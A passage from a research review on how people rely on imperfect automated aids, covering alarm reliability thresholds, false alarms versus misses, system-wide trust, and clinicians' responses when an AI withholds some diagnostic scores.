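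Excitation is riskier than inhibition because strong excitation could push a counter to its threshold before the person has looked at the aircraft. Inhibition only holds back the other answer, so the person still needs some evidence from the screen to decide.

In the model, most of the aid's influence came from inhibition. Much less came from excitation, and the thresholds changed little. In other words, participants treated "conflict" mainly as a reason to doubt that the aircraft would pass safely. This also explains the times in the table, because inhibition doesn't speed up the recommended answer but does slow down the right one when the advice is wrong.

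The bonus scheme gave participants a reason to be careful. Following wrong advice cost nine times as much as rejecting right advice, so someone who always followed the aid would have earned nothing in the aided blocks. Participants read in the instructions that the penalty for following wrong advice was substantially greater, but they did not know the exact amount.

A rough signal-detection calculation shows how much the penalty matters. It assumes that a person is right 89% of the time without the aid, is equally prone to both types of error, and makes errors independently of the aid. To get the most answers right, she should follow the aid readily enough to score 98% when it is right and 63% when it is wrong. To earn the most money, she should be more sceptical and score 93% and 84%. Participants actually scored 94% and 73%, so they discounted the aid too much to maximise accuracy and too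 little to maximise earnings. The weight a doctor should give a score likewise depends on how much harm she would do by following a wrong one.

A follow-up experiment, *Automated decision aids* (2023), compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time. People trusted the less accurate aid less, and it had less effect on their choices and response times. They used it mainly for advice, without counting its answer as evidence in itself. They did count the more accurate aid's answer directly as evidence, and those who did so more reported more trust. As before, people were slower when they correctly overruled the aid than when they had no aid.

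If the same is true of partial advice, a filter that removes most of the errors may also lead people to defer to the remaining outputs, including the few that are wrong.

### How reliable advice needs to be

People can underuse good advice, but they can also keep using advice that is too poor to help them. In 2007, the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of earlier experiments to estimate how reliable an aid must be to be worth having. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, report that estimate as 70%. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, put it closer to 75% and add that people may continue to depend on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

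An ideal user would have no such threshold, because they could ignore a useless aid. The threshold must therefore come from how people behave, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same for every task. In Bartlett and McCarley's 2021 experiment, the 60% aid did not improve performance, but they do not report that it made performance worse. Even with ideal use, a 60% aid would raise a person's d′ only from 2 to 2.06. They tested no aids between 60% and 85%, so their results cannot show where an aid starts to help.

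*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) provides the clearest evidence of harm. In the study, 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for system failures. One group watched the gauges unaided, another had an alarm that never erred, and two had alarms that the researchers called 60% reliable. Over ten failures, one of these two alarms produced three false alarms and one miss, and the other produced three misses and one false alarm.

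| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to respond when not busy | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Time to first look at the gauges when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of viewing time on the gauges when not busy | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
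| Ground targets found when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

When the pilots were busy inspecting a target, those with either unreliable alarm detected far fewer failures than those without an alarm. When the pilots were less busy, every group detected all the failures, and pilots with unreliable alarms responded in less than half the time that unaided pilots needed. The groups were small and each pilot met only ten failures, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

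"60% reliable" can also mean different things. Wickens and colleagues counted four errors against ten failures and left out the time when the alarm was correctly silent. An aid for sorting images, however, is 60% reliable if it gets 60 of 100 images right. By this second measure, an alarm that never sounds is right 95% of the time if only 5% of cases are dangerous. A technical note from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, reports that one system for predicting aircraft conflicts could appear very accurate or very inaccurate depending on how it was analyzed.

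The air traffic experiment by Strickland and colleagues gives another rough estimate of the threshold. Correct advice raised accuracy by 5 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 16, so showing a piece of advice would improve accuracy on average only if it had more than a 76% chance of being right (16 ÷ 21). A designer could use the same calculation to decide which advice to withhold, if people judge the cases without advice as well as they would have with no AI at all.

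The result is close to Wickens and Dixon's threshold, but it applies to people who were right 89% of the time without help and had an aid that was usually right. People are less influenced by a weaker aid, so its errors do less harm. Novices who are right only 60% of the time would lose less accuracy from wrong advice and gain more from right advice. The 70–75% figure is therefore a useful warning but a poor cutoff for filtering advice. Designers would do better to measure how accurate their intended users are without advice.

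### False alarms and misses

Two equally reliable aids can differ in how often they miss dangers and how often they raise false alarms. Designers control this balance by choosing how much evidence should trigger an alarm. They usually set the threshold low because a missed danger tends to be worse than a false alarm. When the danger is rare, a low threshold makes most alarms false. Wickens and Colcombe note that more than half the alarms from some air traffic systems may be false.

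People respond differently to false alarms and misses. In research on alarms, following work by Joachim Meyer, "compliance" means acting when an alarm sounds, and "reliance" means getting on with other work while it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, and misses mainly reduce reliance.

The drone experiment recorded where the pilots were looking, so it shows both effects directly. Busy pilots whose alarm erred mostly by missing failures looked at the gauges within about four seconds of hearing it, as quickly as pilots with a perfect alarm. Pilots who had heard many false alarms took 16 seconds, almost as long as unaided pilots took to notice a failure. Once they looked, they also took about seven seconds longer to respond than pilots with a perfect alarm, apparently to check that the failure was real.

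While the alarms were silent, the effect of misses was stronger. Pilots with the miss-prone alarm spent 18.6% of their viewing time on the gauges, more than pilots with no alarm. They found 61% of the ground targets, compared with 89% for unaided pilots, although the differences between groups on this measure could be due to chance. The alarm was supposed to free pilots' attention for other work, but it seems to have left them with less.

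False alarms also appear to have made pilots trust the alarm less when it was silent. The alarm prone to false alarms missed only one failure in ten, so pilots had little reason to watch the gauges between alarms, but they watched them about as much as unaided pilots did.

Studies have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms or misses are worse. Schuler and Yang cite earlier research in which false alarms did more damage, and busy pilots in the drone simulation also did worst with false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe reached the opposite conclusion in experiments where student pilots kept a cursor on target while watching a display of nearby aircraft. When they changed the alarm from equal numbers of false alarms and misses to four false alarms for every miss, the pilots complied less but did better at both tasks.

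The difference may come from the effects of delay. Aircraft paths become easier to judge as the aircraft get closer, so a pilot who hesitates after an alarm has better information when she decides. In the drone simulation, a failure lasted 30 seconds, and a pilot who hesitated too long missed it. The situation of the doctor with ninety seconds is more like the drone pilot's, because waiting does not make a blurred X-ray clearer.

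If the hospital tool's designers lowered the cut-off for "likely" from 50 to 30, the AI would miss fewer failing hearts but flag more healthy ones. A sensible doctor would then discount "likely" more and "unlikely" less, so she needs a separate weight for each answer, for each cause. People seem to learn separate weights. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined data from earlier studies and found that people were more likely to act on alarms without checking when more of the alarms were true, and more likely to trust silence without checking when silence was more often right. People checked an aid more often when it was less reliable.

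How much weight an aid's alarms and silence should get depends partly on how common threats are. In Schuler and Yang's experiment, the aid missed 11 of 32 threats. Its silence was still right 84% of the time, because most trials contained no threat, while its alarms were right only 70% of the time. By the end of the experiment, participants accepted silence without checking 65% of the time and alarms 54% of the time. An aid that misses many threats can still deserve trust when it is silent, as long as threats are rare.

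### Experience and visible errors

Schuler and Yang followed 41 students through 100 trials to see how these habits develop. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while looking for people in a set of four photographs. They could see only one task at a time, so they had to leave the joystick task to check an alarm. Nobody told them how reliable the aid was, but they saw their results after every trial.

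Participants accepted 29% of alarms without looking at the photographs in the first quarter of the experiment and 54% in the last. The aid's main benefit to them was the attention it saved. They became no better at detecting threats, but their scores on the joystick task rose by almost a third, probably because they spent more time on it.

Few participants accepted alarms at a rate close to the average of 54%. In the last quarter, 31 of the 41 participants had gone to one extreme or the other. About half of those 31 accepted more than 90% of alarms unchecked, and the rest accepted fewer than 10%.

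This adds credibility to the account that Bartlett and McCarley rejected as implausible, in which some people nearly always side with the aid and others almost never do. But that account does not explain every case of discounting. In the experiments by Zonca and colleagues, participants' average weights on the advice clustered around 0.36, with a standard deviation of only 0.10, so nearly everyone discounted it to some degree.

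People can come to depend less on an aid as they gain experience. In the air traffic study, the aid influenced participants less in their second session than in their first. They had only one task, so accepting advice unchecked did not free their attention for anything else, and they had become more accurate themselves.

People can learn from an adviser's errors only if they see them. A new user should react much more strongly to a single error than an experienced one, because she has seen fewer cases. If an AI has been right in 8 of its first 10 cases, one more error lowers its record from 80% to 73%, but if it has been right in 80 of 100, one more error lowers it only to 79%.

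Most of these experiments showed participants how each trial turned out, but a doctor may not find out for days, or ever, whether the AI was right. Without that feedback, she can only compare its answers with her own. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, she is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will then disagree in 38% of cases. If she assumes she was right each time, the AI will seem right only 62% of the time, and she will discount its advice too much. A less accurate doctor will disagree with the AI more often and judge it even more harshly, although she needs its help more.

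The errors that people notice are also not representative of all the errors an aid makes. Wickens and Colcombe cite earlier evidence that people's dependence on an aid can change with how obvious its errors are. If the AI gives a healthy heart on a clear X-ray a score of 95, the doctor will probably see the mistake and may reasonably wonder what else it gets wrong, but she may never notice the same mistake on a blurred X-ray.

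Filtering by confidence may not hide the errors that damage her trust most, because a wrong score of 95 would pass the filter. After catching an error like that, she may also doubt the pneumonia and COPD scores.

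## How one unreliable part affects use of the rest

A doctor who catches the AI giving a wrong heart failure score may stop believing only its heart failure scores (component-specific trust), or may also become less willing to believe its pneumonia and COPD scores (system-wide trust).

Partial advice can help more when trust is system-wide than when it is component-specific. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time on pneumonia and COPD but only 60% of the time on heart failure. By the earlier rule for yes-or-no questions, the doctor should overrule a pneumonia or COPD score only when she is more than 90% sure of her own answer, and a heart failure score only when she is more than 60% sure. If she judges every score by the tool's average reliability of 80%, she will overrule too many pneumonia and COPD scores and too few heart failure scores. Withholding the heart failure score raises the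 average for the scores she sees to 90%, so she would then use the other two correctly. A doctor with component-specific trust already uses those two correctly, so withholding only spares her the unreliable heart failure score.

### Experiments with several gauges

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people do a tracking task that simulated flying a drone while watching two gauges for failures. Each gauge had its own automated aid. According to Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, the aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and participants could follow or ignore them. An unreliable aid lowered trust in a reliable one beside it. Keller and Rice concluded that people merged their experience of both aids into one estimate of the whole system's reliability. If they simply averaged the two,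 a perfect aid paired with a 75% aid would seem 87.5% reliable.

With only two gauges, one unreliable aid is half the system, so later experiments added more reliable ones. Winter and colleagues describe a version with four gauges, three of which had perfect aids. Participants showed system-wide trust even when they had accurate and detailed information about each aid's reliability. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) also used four gauges in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*. They found that information and feedback improved performance, but participants' rates of agreement with the aids remained largely system-wide. This is a point in favour of withholding a bad score rather than labelling it, since a warning beside the heart failure score might not stop the doctor from doubting the others.

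*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) reports an experiment with up to eight gauges, in which one aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. The unreliable aid affected how people used the perfect ones. Averaging across all eight aids would have lowered the perfect ones' apparent reliability by less than four percentage points, so people may give failures more weight than an average does. False alarms reduced trust in the other aids more than misses did, making people less willing both to act on those aids' alarms and to assume that nothing was wrong when they were silent.

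Distrust of one component can also spread to others in people who have never used any of them. Winter and colleagues asked 98 people to imagine a flight, and some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those people reported less trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screens. The researchers call this partly illogical because the devices are independent, but a passenger might reasonably suspect that an airline with faulty masks is careless about maintenance in general.

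The doctor could reason in the same way. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the tool is good, with each score right 90% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is poor, with each score right 60% of the time. She then expects a score to be right 84% of the time. One wrong heart failure score makes the two possibilities equally likely, so she should now expect the pneumonia score to be right only 75% of the time. This reasoning did not apply to people who knew that the other gauges had perfect aids. But a hospital AI may score all three causes from the same blurred X-ray, in which case it is sensible to trust the other scores somewhat less after one is wrong.

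### When people keep components apart

Some experiments have found component-specific trust. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. Trust in that subsystem could change without affecting trust in the other two. In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) point out that these participants ran the plant over several days, whereas most later studies gave students less than an hour with the system.

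Professional experience may help too. In *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, Dolan (2024) reports an experiment in which 13 experienced fighter pilots supervised four drones at a time in a cockpit simulator. An unreliable drone did not significantly reduce their trust in the reliable ones, but it increased their workload. With only 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a modest drop in trust.

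Giving components different labels or appearances seems to have little effect. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities had no significant effect on the pilots. Lopez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people still based their trust on the system as a whole, even when the drones differed in colour, size and wing shape. They suspected that people needed to see the components as separate agents, so they gave each one a voice.

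In the experiment, 82 students used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or by delegating to a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different voice for each room. For the first 12 trials, every room worked perfectly. For the next 48, the living room worked only 60% of the time. Students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each phase.

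| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Average trust in the other rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Living room tasks delegated | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Other rooms' tasks delegated | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

Trust fell only in the living room among students who heard four voices, while trust in the other rooms rose among those who heard one. Lopez and colleagues count the rise as system-wide trust because a fault in one room was followed by changes in the others, but it is the opposite of what happened with the gauges. The reliable rooms may have looked better by contrast with the faulty one, and an earlier study of paired machines found a similar effect. Students may also have learned that the other rooms worked, since 46 is a low rating for lights that had never failed,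 but that doesn't explain why students with four voices didn't learn the same thing. No group had four reliable rooms throughout, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the fault from the effect of practice.

The number of voices had no significant effect on what students delegated. In the table, students with one voice appear to have delegated more work in the reliable rooms, but the difference could be due to chance. A design that changes people's ratings may therefore not change their decisions.

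The task was also undemanding. Students had no deadline and no second task, and they could easily set the lights themselves. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people need such conditions to judge each component separately, and that the time limits and heavy workloads in earlier experiments led people to base their trust on the system as a whole. Nobody had tested this directly, but if they are right, a doctor with ninety seconds is more likely than the students to judge the tool as a whole.

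### One assistant for several tasks

General-purpose assistants raise the same question on a larger scale, because people use one system for jobs it does well and jobs it does badly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Each person did ten trials of each task, with the order of tasks varied. On each trial they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

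People carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher that someone rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. If one person finishes the grammar task believing the AI is 40% accurate, and another finishes the picture task believing it is 80% accurate, their starting estimates for trip planning will be 12 to 16 points apart. Experience then corrects those estimates slowly, because people changed their beliefs only about half as much as the evidence warranted. These beliefs were also the main influence on whether people let the AI answer.

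Trust spread in both directions, so an assistant's success at an easy task can lead people to accept bad answers on a hard one. In the hospital, a run of accurate pneumonia scores might make the doctor too ready to believe a heart failure score. Withholding the heart failure score prevents that mistake, however much she trusts the tool overall.

### Showing the steps behind a verdict

Some advice has parts that depend on one another. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can use an AI's visible steps to reject its faulty conclusion. The study asked 233 people to judge ten factual claims using extracts from Wikipedia. An AI split each claim into three smaller facts, checked each one and combined the results into a verdict of true or false. For a claim about a trade agreement, for example, it checked whether the agreement was a treaty, whether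 it extended the trading system to services, and whether every member of the World Trade Organization had joined.

The researchers chose the claims so that the AI's verdict was right on seven and wrong on three. In each wrong case, the AI had made a mistake on one or two of the smaller facts. Participants gave their own answer, saw the verdict and then gave a final answer. One group saw only the verdict. Another also saw the AI's steps and its answer to each. A third group judged every step themselves before seeing the AI's answers, and a fourth did the same and also rated how useful each document was.

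| | Verdict only | Steps shown | Steps judged | Steps judged, documents rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 86% | 86% | 80% | 74% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 34% | 24% | 34% | 32% |
| Accuracy on all ten claims | 71% | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 80% | 83% | 75% | 72% |
| Correct first answers kept against wrong advice | 73% | 47% | 65% | 46% |

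Showing people the steps made them more likely to abandon a correct answer of their own for a wrong verdict, perhaps because a verdict that comes with three steps looks better supported. Having people judge the steps beforehand undid most of that harm, but it also made them about seven percentage points less accurate when the AI was right.

He and colleagues conclude that when the AI is misleading, people can do better by working through its steps than by seeing only its verdict. Their results for individual claims only weakly support this. On a claim about a species of moth, 26% of people who judged the steps got the answer right, compared with 9% of those who saw only the verdict. On a claim about a luxury train company, where two of the AI's three steps were wrong, 15% of those who judged the steps were right, compared with 33% of those who saw only the verdict. Averaged over the three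 misleading claims, the two groups did equally well.

The loss on correct verdicts probably came from people's own mistakes. In the two groups that judged steps, people judged 73% of them correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would have judged all three steps correctly on 39% of claims (0.73³). They would therefore have disagreed with the AI about at least one step on most claims, even if the AI had made no mistakes.

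Steps that people could not check may also have lowered accuracy. For each of two claims the AI got right, the documents did not settle one of the three facts. On the true claim, accuracy was 80% among people who saw only the verdict and 50% among those who judged the steps. On the false claim, accuracy was nearly the same in both groups (87% and 84%). This pattern is consistent with people treating an unconfirmed step as a reason to answer "false".

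People who judged the steps well did better overall. When the researchers split the two groups at the midpoint of step accuracy, the better half got 70% of the claims right and the worse half 58%. The better half more often replaced their own wrong answer with the AI's correct one (59% versus 41%), but were no better at resisting wrong advice (56% versus 55%). They also did no better than people who saw only the verdict, despite the extra work of judging the steps. Rating the documents worsened performance, and people who did it reported more mental demand than any other group.

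It is often correct to reject a whole verdict because of one bad step, since a claim with three necessary parts is false if any part is false. The hospital's three scores don't depend on one another in this way, so a doctor who finds that the heart failure score is wrong needs another reason to reject the pneumonia score, such as a blur in the image that affects both.

### From a visible fault to a missing part

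In all these experiments, the unreliable part stayed in view. Researchers compared it with a reliable part in the same position, or compared people's trust before and after it began to fail. The gauge experiments therefore support the idea that people use good components more when they don't see a bad one failing beside them. They don't show that leaving out an unreliable component works as well as replacing it with a good one. When the tool withholds a score, the doctor has to judge that cause on her own, and she may draw conclusions about the tool from the missing score.

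Withholding a wrong score can protect her trust in the other scores only if she would have noticed the error. If she never discovers that the score of 68 was wrong, it cannot damage her trust in the pneumonia score, so hiding it protects only her judgement of the heart.

The gauge experiments also kept the same aid unreliable throughout, so participants had a chance to learn which one to doubt. A filter based on confidence might withhold the heart failure score for one patient and the pneumonia score for the next. To match the filter through component-specific trust, the doctor would have to learn when each score fails, for example that heart failure scores are poor when the X-ray is blurred. That is harder than learning to ignore one gauge, so the filter has more opportunity to help.

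However, the students with one voice assistant may have valued its good components more because they could compare them with a bad one. If people do this, hiding the bad component could reduce their use of the rest.

An experiment could settle the question by giving every doctor identical pneumonia and COPD scores. One group would also see unreliable heart failure scores, a second would see a notice that the heart failure score was withheld, and a third would use a tool that had never covered heart failure. If the second and third groups gave the pneumonia scores equal weight, and more weight than the first group did, then removing the unreliable scores would have kept doctors from discounting the reliable ones. If the second group gave them less weight than the third, the notice itself would have reduced doctors' trust in the tool.

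## What people infer when part of the advice is withheld

In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, another version of the paper that supplied the three-cause task, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians left more conditions untreated when an AI tool withheld its score than when they had no tool. Simulations usually miss this difference because they treat a withheld score as if there were no AI.

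### The experiment with 259 clinicians

The participants came from hospitals in nine US states and had a median of five years in practice. About three-quarters were physicians, and nearly all the rest were physician assistants or nurse practitioners, whose training is shorter. Each participant judged nine patients with acute respiratory failure, drawn from 45 that the researchers had adapted from real hospital records. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record and scored how likely each cause was, and their average score determined the correct answer.

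Participants read the patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They then rated how likely each cause was, from 0 to 100, and chose treatments. They judged the first three patients without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 people to full advice and 134 to partial advice. Participants saw the AI's scores before answering, whereas people in judge-advisor experiments commit to a view first.

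The AI made 135 predictions, one per cause for each patient, and 75% of them were right. The researchers picked out 28 predictions by hand, covering 23 patients, and 10% of these predictions were right. Under partial advice, the message "the model defers to you" replaced these 28 scores. Both groups saw scores from the other 107, which were 91% right. The filter hid about 25 errors and only three right answers, but about ten errors stayed on the screen. Three of each participant's six AI-assisted patients had at least one unreliable prediction.

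The partial-advice group had to pass a comprehension check on what a deferral meant. Participants were given three options: the tool had judged the condition absent, it had judged the condition present, or it was giving no view either way and the clinician should decide alone. They could not continue until they chose the third, so anyone who later treated a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent had already rejected that interpretation.

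The table shows how participants did on the 28 unreliable predictions, with 95% confidence intervals for diagnosis.

| | No advice | Full advice | Partial advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Present conditions left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Absent conditions treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% (49–76%) | 53% (39–67%) | 62% (47–74%) |
| Present conditions not diagnosed | 39% (30–48%) | 44% (35–54%) | 46% (37–56%) |
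| Absent conditions diagnosed | 28% (14–47%) | 44% (25–65%) | 21% (10–39%) |

Full advice increased both overtreatment and undertreatment, as one would expect when nearly all the scores were wrong. Partial advice eliminated almost all of the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Out of every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians still left 11 more untreated than they had without AI.

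The treatment figures are as uncertain as the diagnostic ones. In the original analysis, whose estimates differ by a few points, treatment accuracy was 64% without advice (54–73%), 53% with full advice (42–63%) and 58% with partial advice (47–67%). The false positive rate for treatment was 38% without advice (22–57%), 53% with full advice (34–71%) and 40% with partial advice (23–59%). In that analysis, full advice significantly lowered accuracy and significantly raised the false positive rate. Partial advice did not significantly lower accuracy, but it significantly raised the share of needed treatments that clinicians missed.

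The intervals are wide because each average is based on the same 28 predictions, some much harder than others. Given the survey's design, each policy should have produced between 450 and 500 answers about these predictions. The comparisons between policies are more reliable than the intervals suggest because the same patients appeared under all three.

Everyone judged the patients without AI first, so practice or fatigue could account for part of any difference from no advice. Full and partial advice came at the same point in the survey, but Jabbour and colleagues tested each only against no advice, so the five-point difference in treatment accuracy between them was not tested for significance.

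The harm from partial advice also appears mainly in treatment. The researchers chose a sample size that could detect a ten-point change in diagnostic accuracy, and accuracy with partial advice was within a point of accuracy with no advice. Missed diagnoses rose by seven points, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The researchers converted the difficulty ratings to numbers from 1 to 4. For patients with unreliable predictions, the average was 1.17 without advice (1.11–1.23), 1.20 with full advice (1.13–1.28) and 1.27 with partial advice (1.20–1.35). The difference of 0.10 between the lowest and highest averages is equivalent to one rating in ten moving up one step. All three averages are close to "Not at all difficult", which is odd because clinicians often got these patients' treatment wrong.

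Participants took a median of 19 minutes to complete the survey with full advice and 20 with partial advice. Both times include the three patients without AI, and the comprehension check could account for the extra minute. There was no time limit, and participants could stop and return later, so the experiment cannot show how a doctor with ninety seconds would react to a missing score.

An exploratory comparison suggests that less training made people more susceptible to wrong scores. The diagnostic accuracy of physician assistants and nurse practitioners fell from 68% without advice to 45% with full advice, and was 59% with partial advice. For physicians, the figures were 64%, 58% and 62%. In the original analysis, full advice lowered physicians' treatment accuracy by nine points, and accuracy was only two points higher with partial advice than with full advice. Previous experience with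 AI made little difference. The researchers ran no significance tests on any of these groups, and only 66 participants were physician assistants or nurse practitioners.

The experiment also offers some evidence on whether hiding bad scores helps people use the good ones. On the 107 reliable predictions, treatment accuracy was 76% without advice (63–86%), 81% with full advice (69–89%) and 83% with partial advice (71–90%). Diagnostic accuracy was 86% under both advice policies. Partial advice therefore had a two-point advantage in treatment and none in diagnosis, which is little sign that seeing the bad scores made people distrust the whole system. But the researchers describe no feedback on participants' answers, so people who saw all the scores may not have noticed the errors.

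### Silence as a sign of health

The simplest explanation for the missed conditions is that clinicians took a lack of advice about a condition to mean it was probably absent, even though they had passed the comprehension check. Jabbour and colleagues consider this possible, because passing the check does not prove that someone fully understood the message or kept it in mind.

The sensitivity measure d′, which reflects how well a clinician tells sick from healthy, can test this explanation. If silence only makes her more reluctant to answer "present", she should miss more conditions and raise fewer false alarms, but her d′ should stay the same. The diagnoses fit this well, since d′, calculated from the average error rates in the table, is 0.86 without advice and 0.91 with partial advice, but 0.30 with full advice.

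The idea that clinicians read silence as "absent" explains their treatment choices less well. For treatments, d′ was 0.75 without advice, 0.43 with partial advice and 0.10 with full advice. If clinicians had read silence as "absent", they should have given fewer needless treatments, but they gave about as many as before. Something else must have made their treatment choices worse, unless the difference is due to chance. These d′ values are rough calculations from averages, and no one has tested the differences between them.

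Participants who took a withheld score to mean "absent" would also have been wrong about half the time in this experiment. Always choosing the more common answer for the unreliable predictions would have been right 53.5% of the time, so either 46.5% or 53.5% of those conditions were present. Across all 135 predictions, the more common answer, presumably "absent", was right 68% of the time. A withheld score was therefore, if anything, a reason to be more suspicious that the condition was present, though participants had no way of knowing this.

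The habit of reading silence as an all-clear may come from alarms, whose silence is informative. Suppose 30% of a hospital's breathless patients have heart failure, and an alarm sounds for 90% of them and 10% of the others. When the alarm stays silent, the chance of heart failure falls from 30% to 4.5%. If the system also withholds 20% of its results at random and shows nothing in their place, the chance after silence is 11.5%, more than twice the 4.5% a doctor would assume by taking silence as an all-clear. If it instead shows a notice each time it randomly withholds a result, the chance for those patients stays at 30%.

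*MDEF-AI*, a 2026 proposal for evaluating clinical AI, uses the term "AI Omission Trust" for the tendency to treat a missing alert or a low score as evidence that a patient is safe, without considering how often the system misses things. It predicts that this tendency becomes more dangerous as clinicians trust a system more. The argument is theoretical and concerns systems that stay silent because they found nothing. A system that announces it is abstaining ought to be safer, but Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that an announcement may not be enough.

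Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms can mislead people when it leaves a cancer unmarked. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, used data from a British breast-screening trial to study how the software's mistakes affect its users. The standard analysis found that the software made no net difference to detection. Alberdi says in AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report: CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* that a further analysis of cancers the software had failed to mark correctly found that it was biasing people's decisions. Those mammogram readers saw no notice that the software was abstaining, so the finding applies most directly to systems that withhold advice without notice.

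### Causes that come to mind

The displayed scores may also have drawn clinicians' attention away from the withheld cause. A doctor who sees a score of 84 for pneumonia has an explanation for her patient's breathlessness and may look less hard for heart failure.

People underrate possibilities that nobody names. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students estimated how often various faults stop a car from starting. Those who saw a complete diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram without the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, so their figure for "other" should have been 46.8%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the omissions. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought cars were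 less likely to fail to start.

People might have had other reasons for these answers, such as doubt about which category a fault belonged to. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested several explanations and concluded that such estimates are broadly vulnerable to bias in the causes that come to mind. Ambiguous categories added to the problem.

Doctors can judge a diagnosis more likely when some of the alternatives are not named. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 junior hospital doctors the same case of abdominal pain in a young woman. Half of them estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two infections. The average estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

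The effect also extends to what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with fever and headache to 148 medical students. When the text mentioned only sinusitis as an example of a possible diagnosis, 20% of students recommended a head scan. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did.

These experiments give a strong reason not to remove a row from the screen without telling the user. They explain the clinicians' misses less well, because the withheld cause's name stayed on screen beside the deferral message and participants had to enter a likelihood for it. The three causes could also occur together, so a high estimate for pneumonia did not require a low one for heart failure. Participants might still have focused on the causes with numbers.

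If the displayed causes draw attention away from the withheld one, clinicians should miss heart failure mostly in patients with a high score for pneumonia or COPD. If clinicians instead assume heart failure is absent because the AI doesn't show it, they should miss it about as often when both displayed scores are low as when one is high. The existing answers could probably be used to distinguish these explanations, but with only 23 patients the result would be unreliable.

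Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that a deferral made patients seem harder and pushed clinicians from quick, intuitive judgement into slow analysis, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. The higher difficulty ratings fit this. However, slow analysis does not obviously explain why clinicians missed conditions but raised fewer false alarms in their diagnoses, and the survey times show no clear sign that they worked more slowly.

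### The wording of the notice

The experiment with clinicians used only one deferral message, so it cannot show whether different wording would have helped. Bondi and colleagues compared several messages using the camera-trap images described earlier. They recruited 198 people online and showed each person 80 images that the filter had deferred to humans. Each person judged 20 images under each of four conditions, without being told that the filter had deferred on all 80.

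| What appeared with the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No information from the AI | 58.4% |
| The AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
| The AI had deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from the averages the researchers report. Announcing the deferral raised accuracy by about three points overall, and showing the prediction lowered it by two to three, both statistically significant effects. Accuracy here was higher with a notice in place of the prediction than with no message, with the prediction alone, or, apparently, with the prediction and a warning.

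The predictions did harm partly because the researchers had selected images on which the AI was right exactly half the time. It had been right on nine out of ten images in the practice round, so participants had reason to expect much better. Seeing a prediction without a notice raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong.

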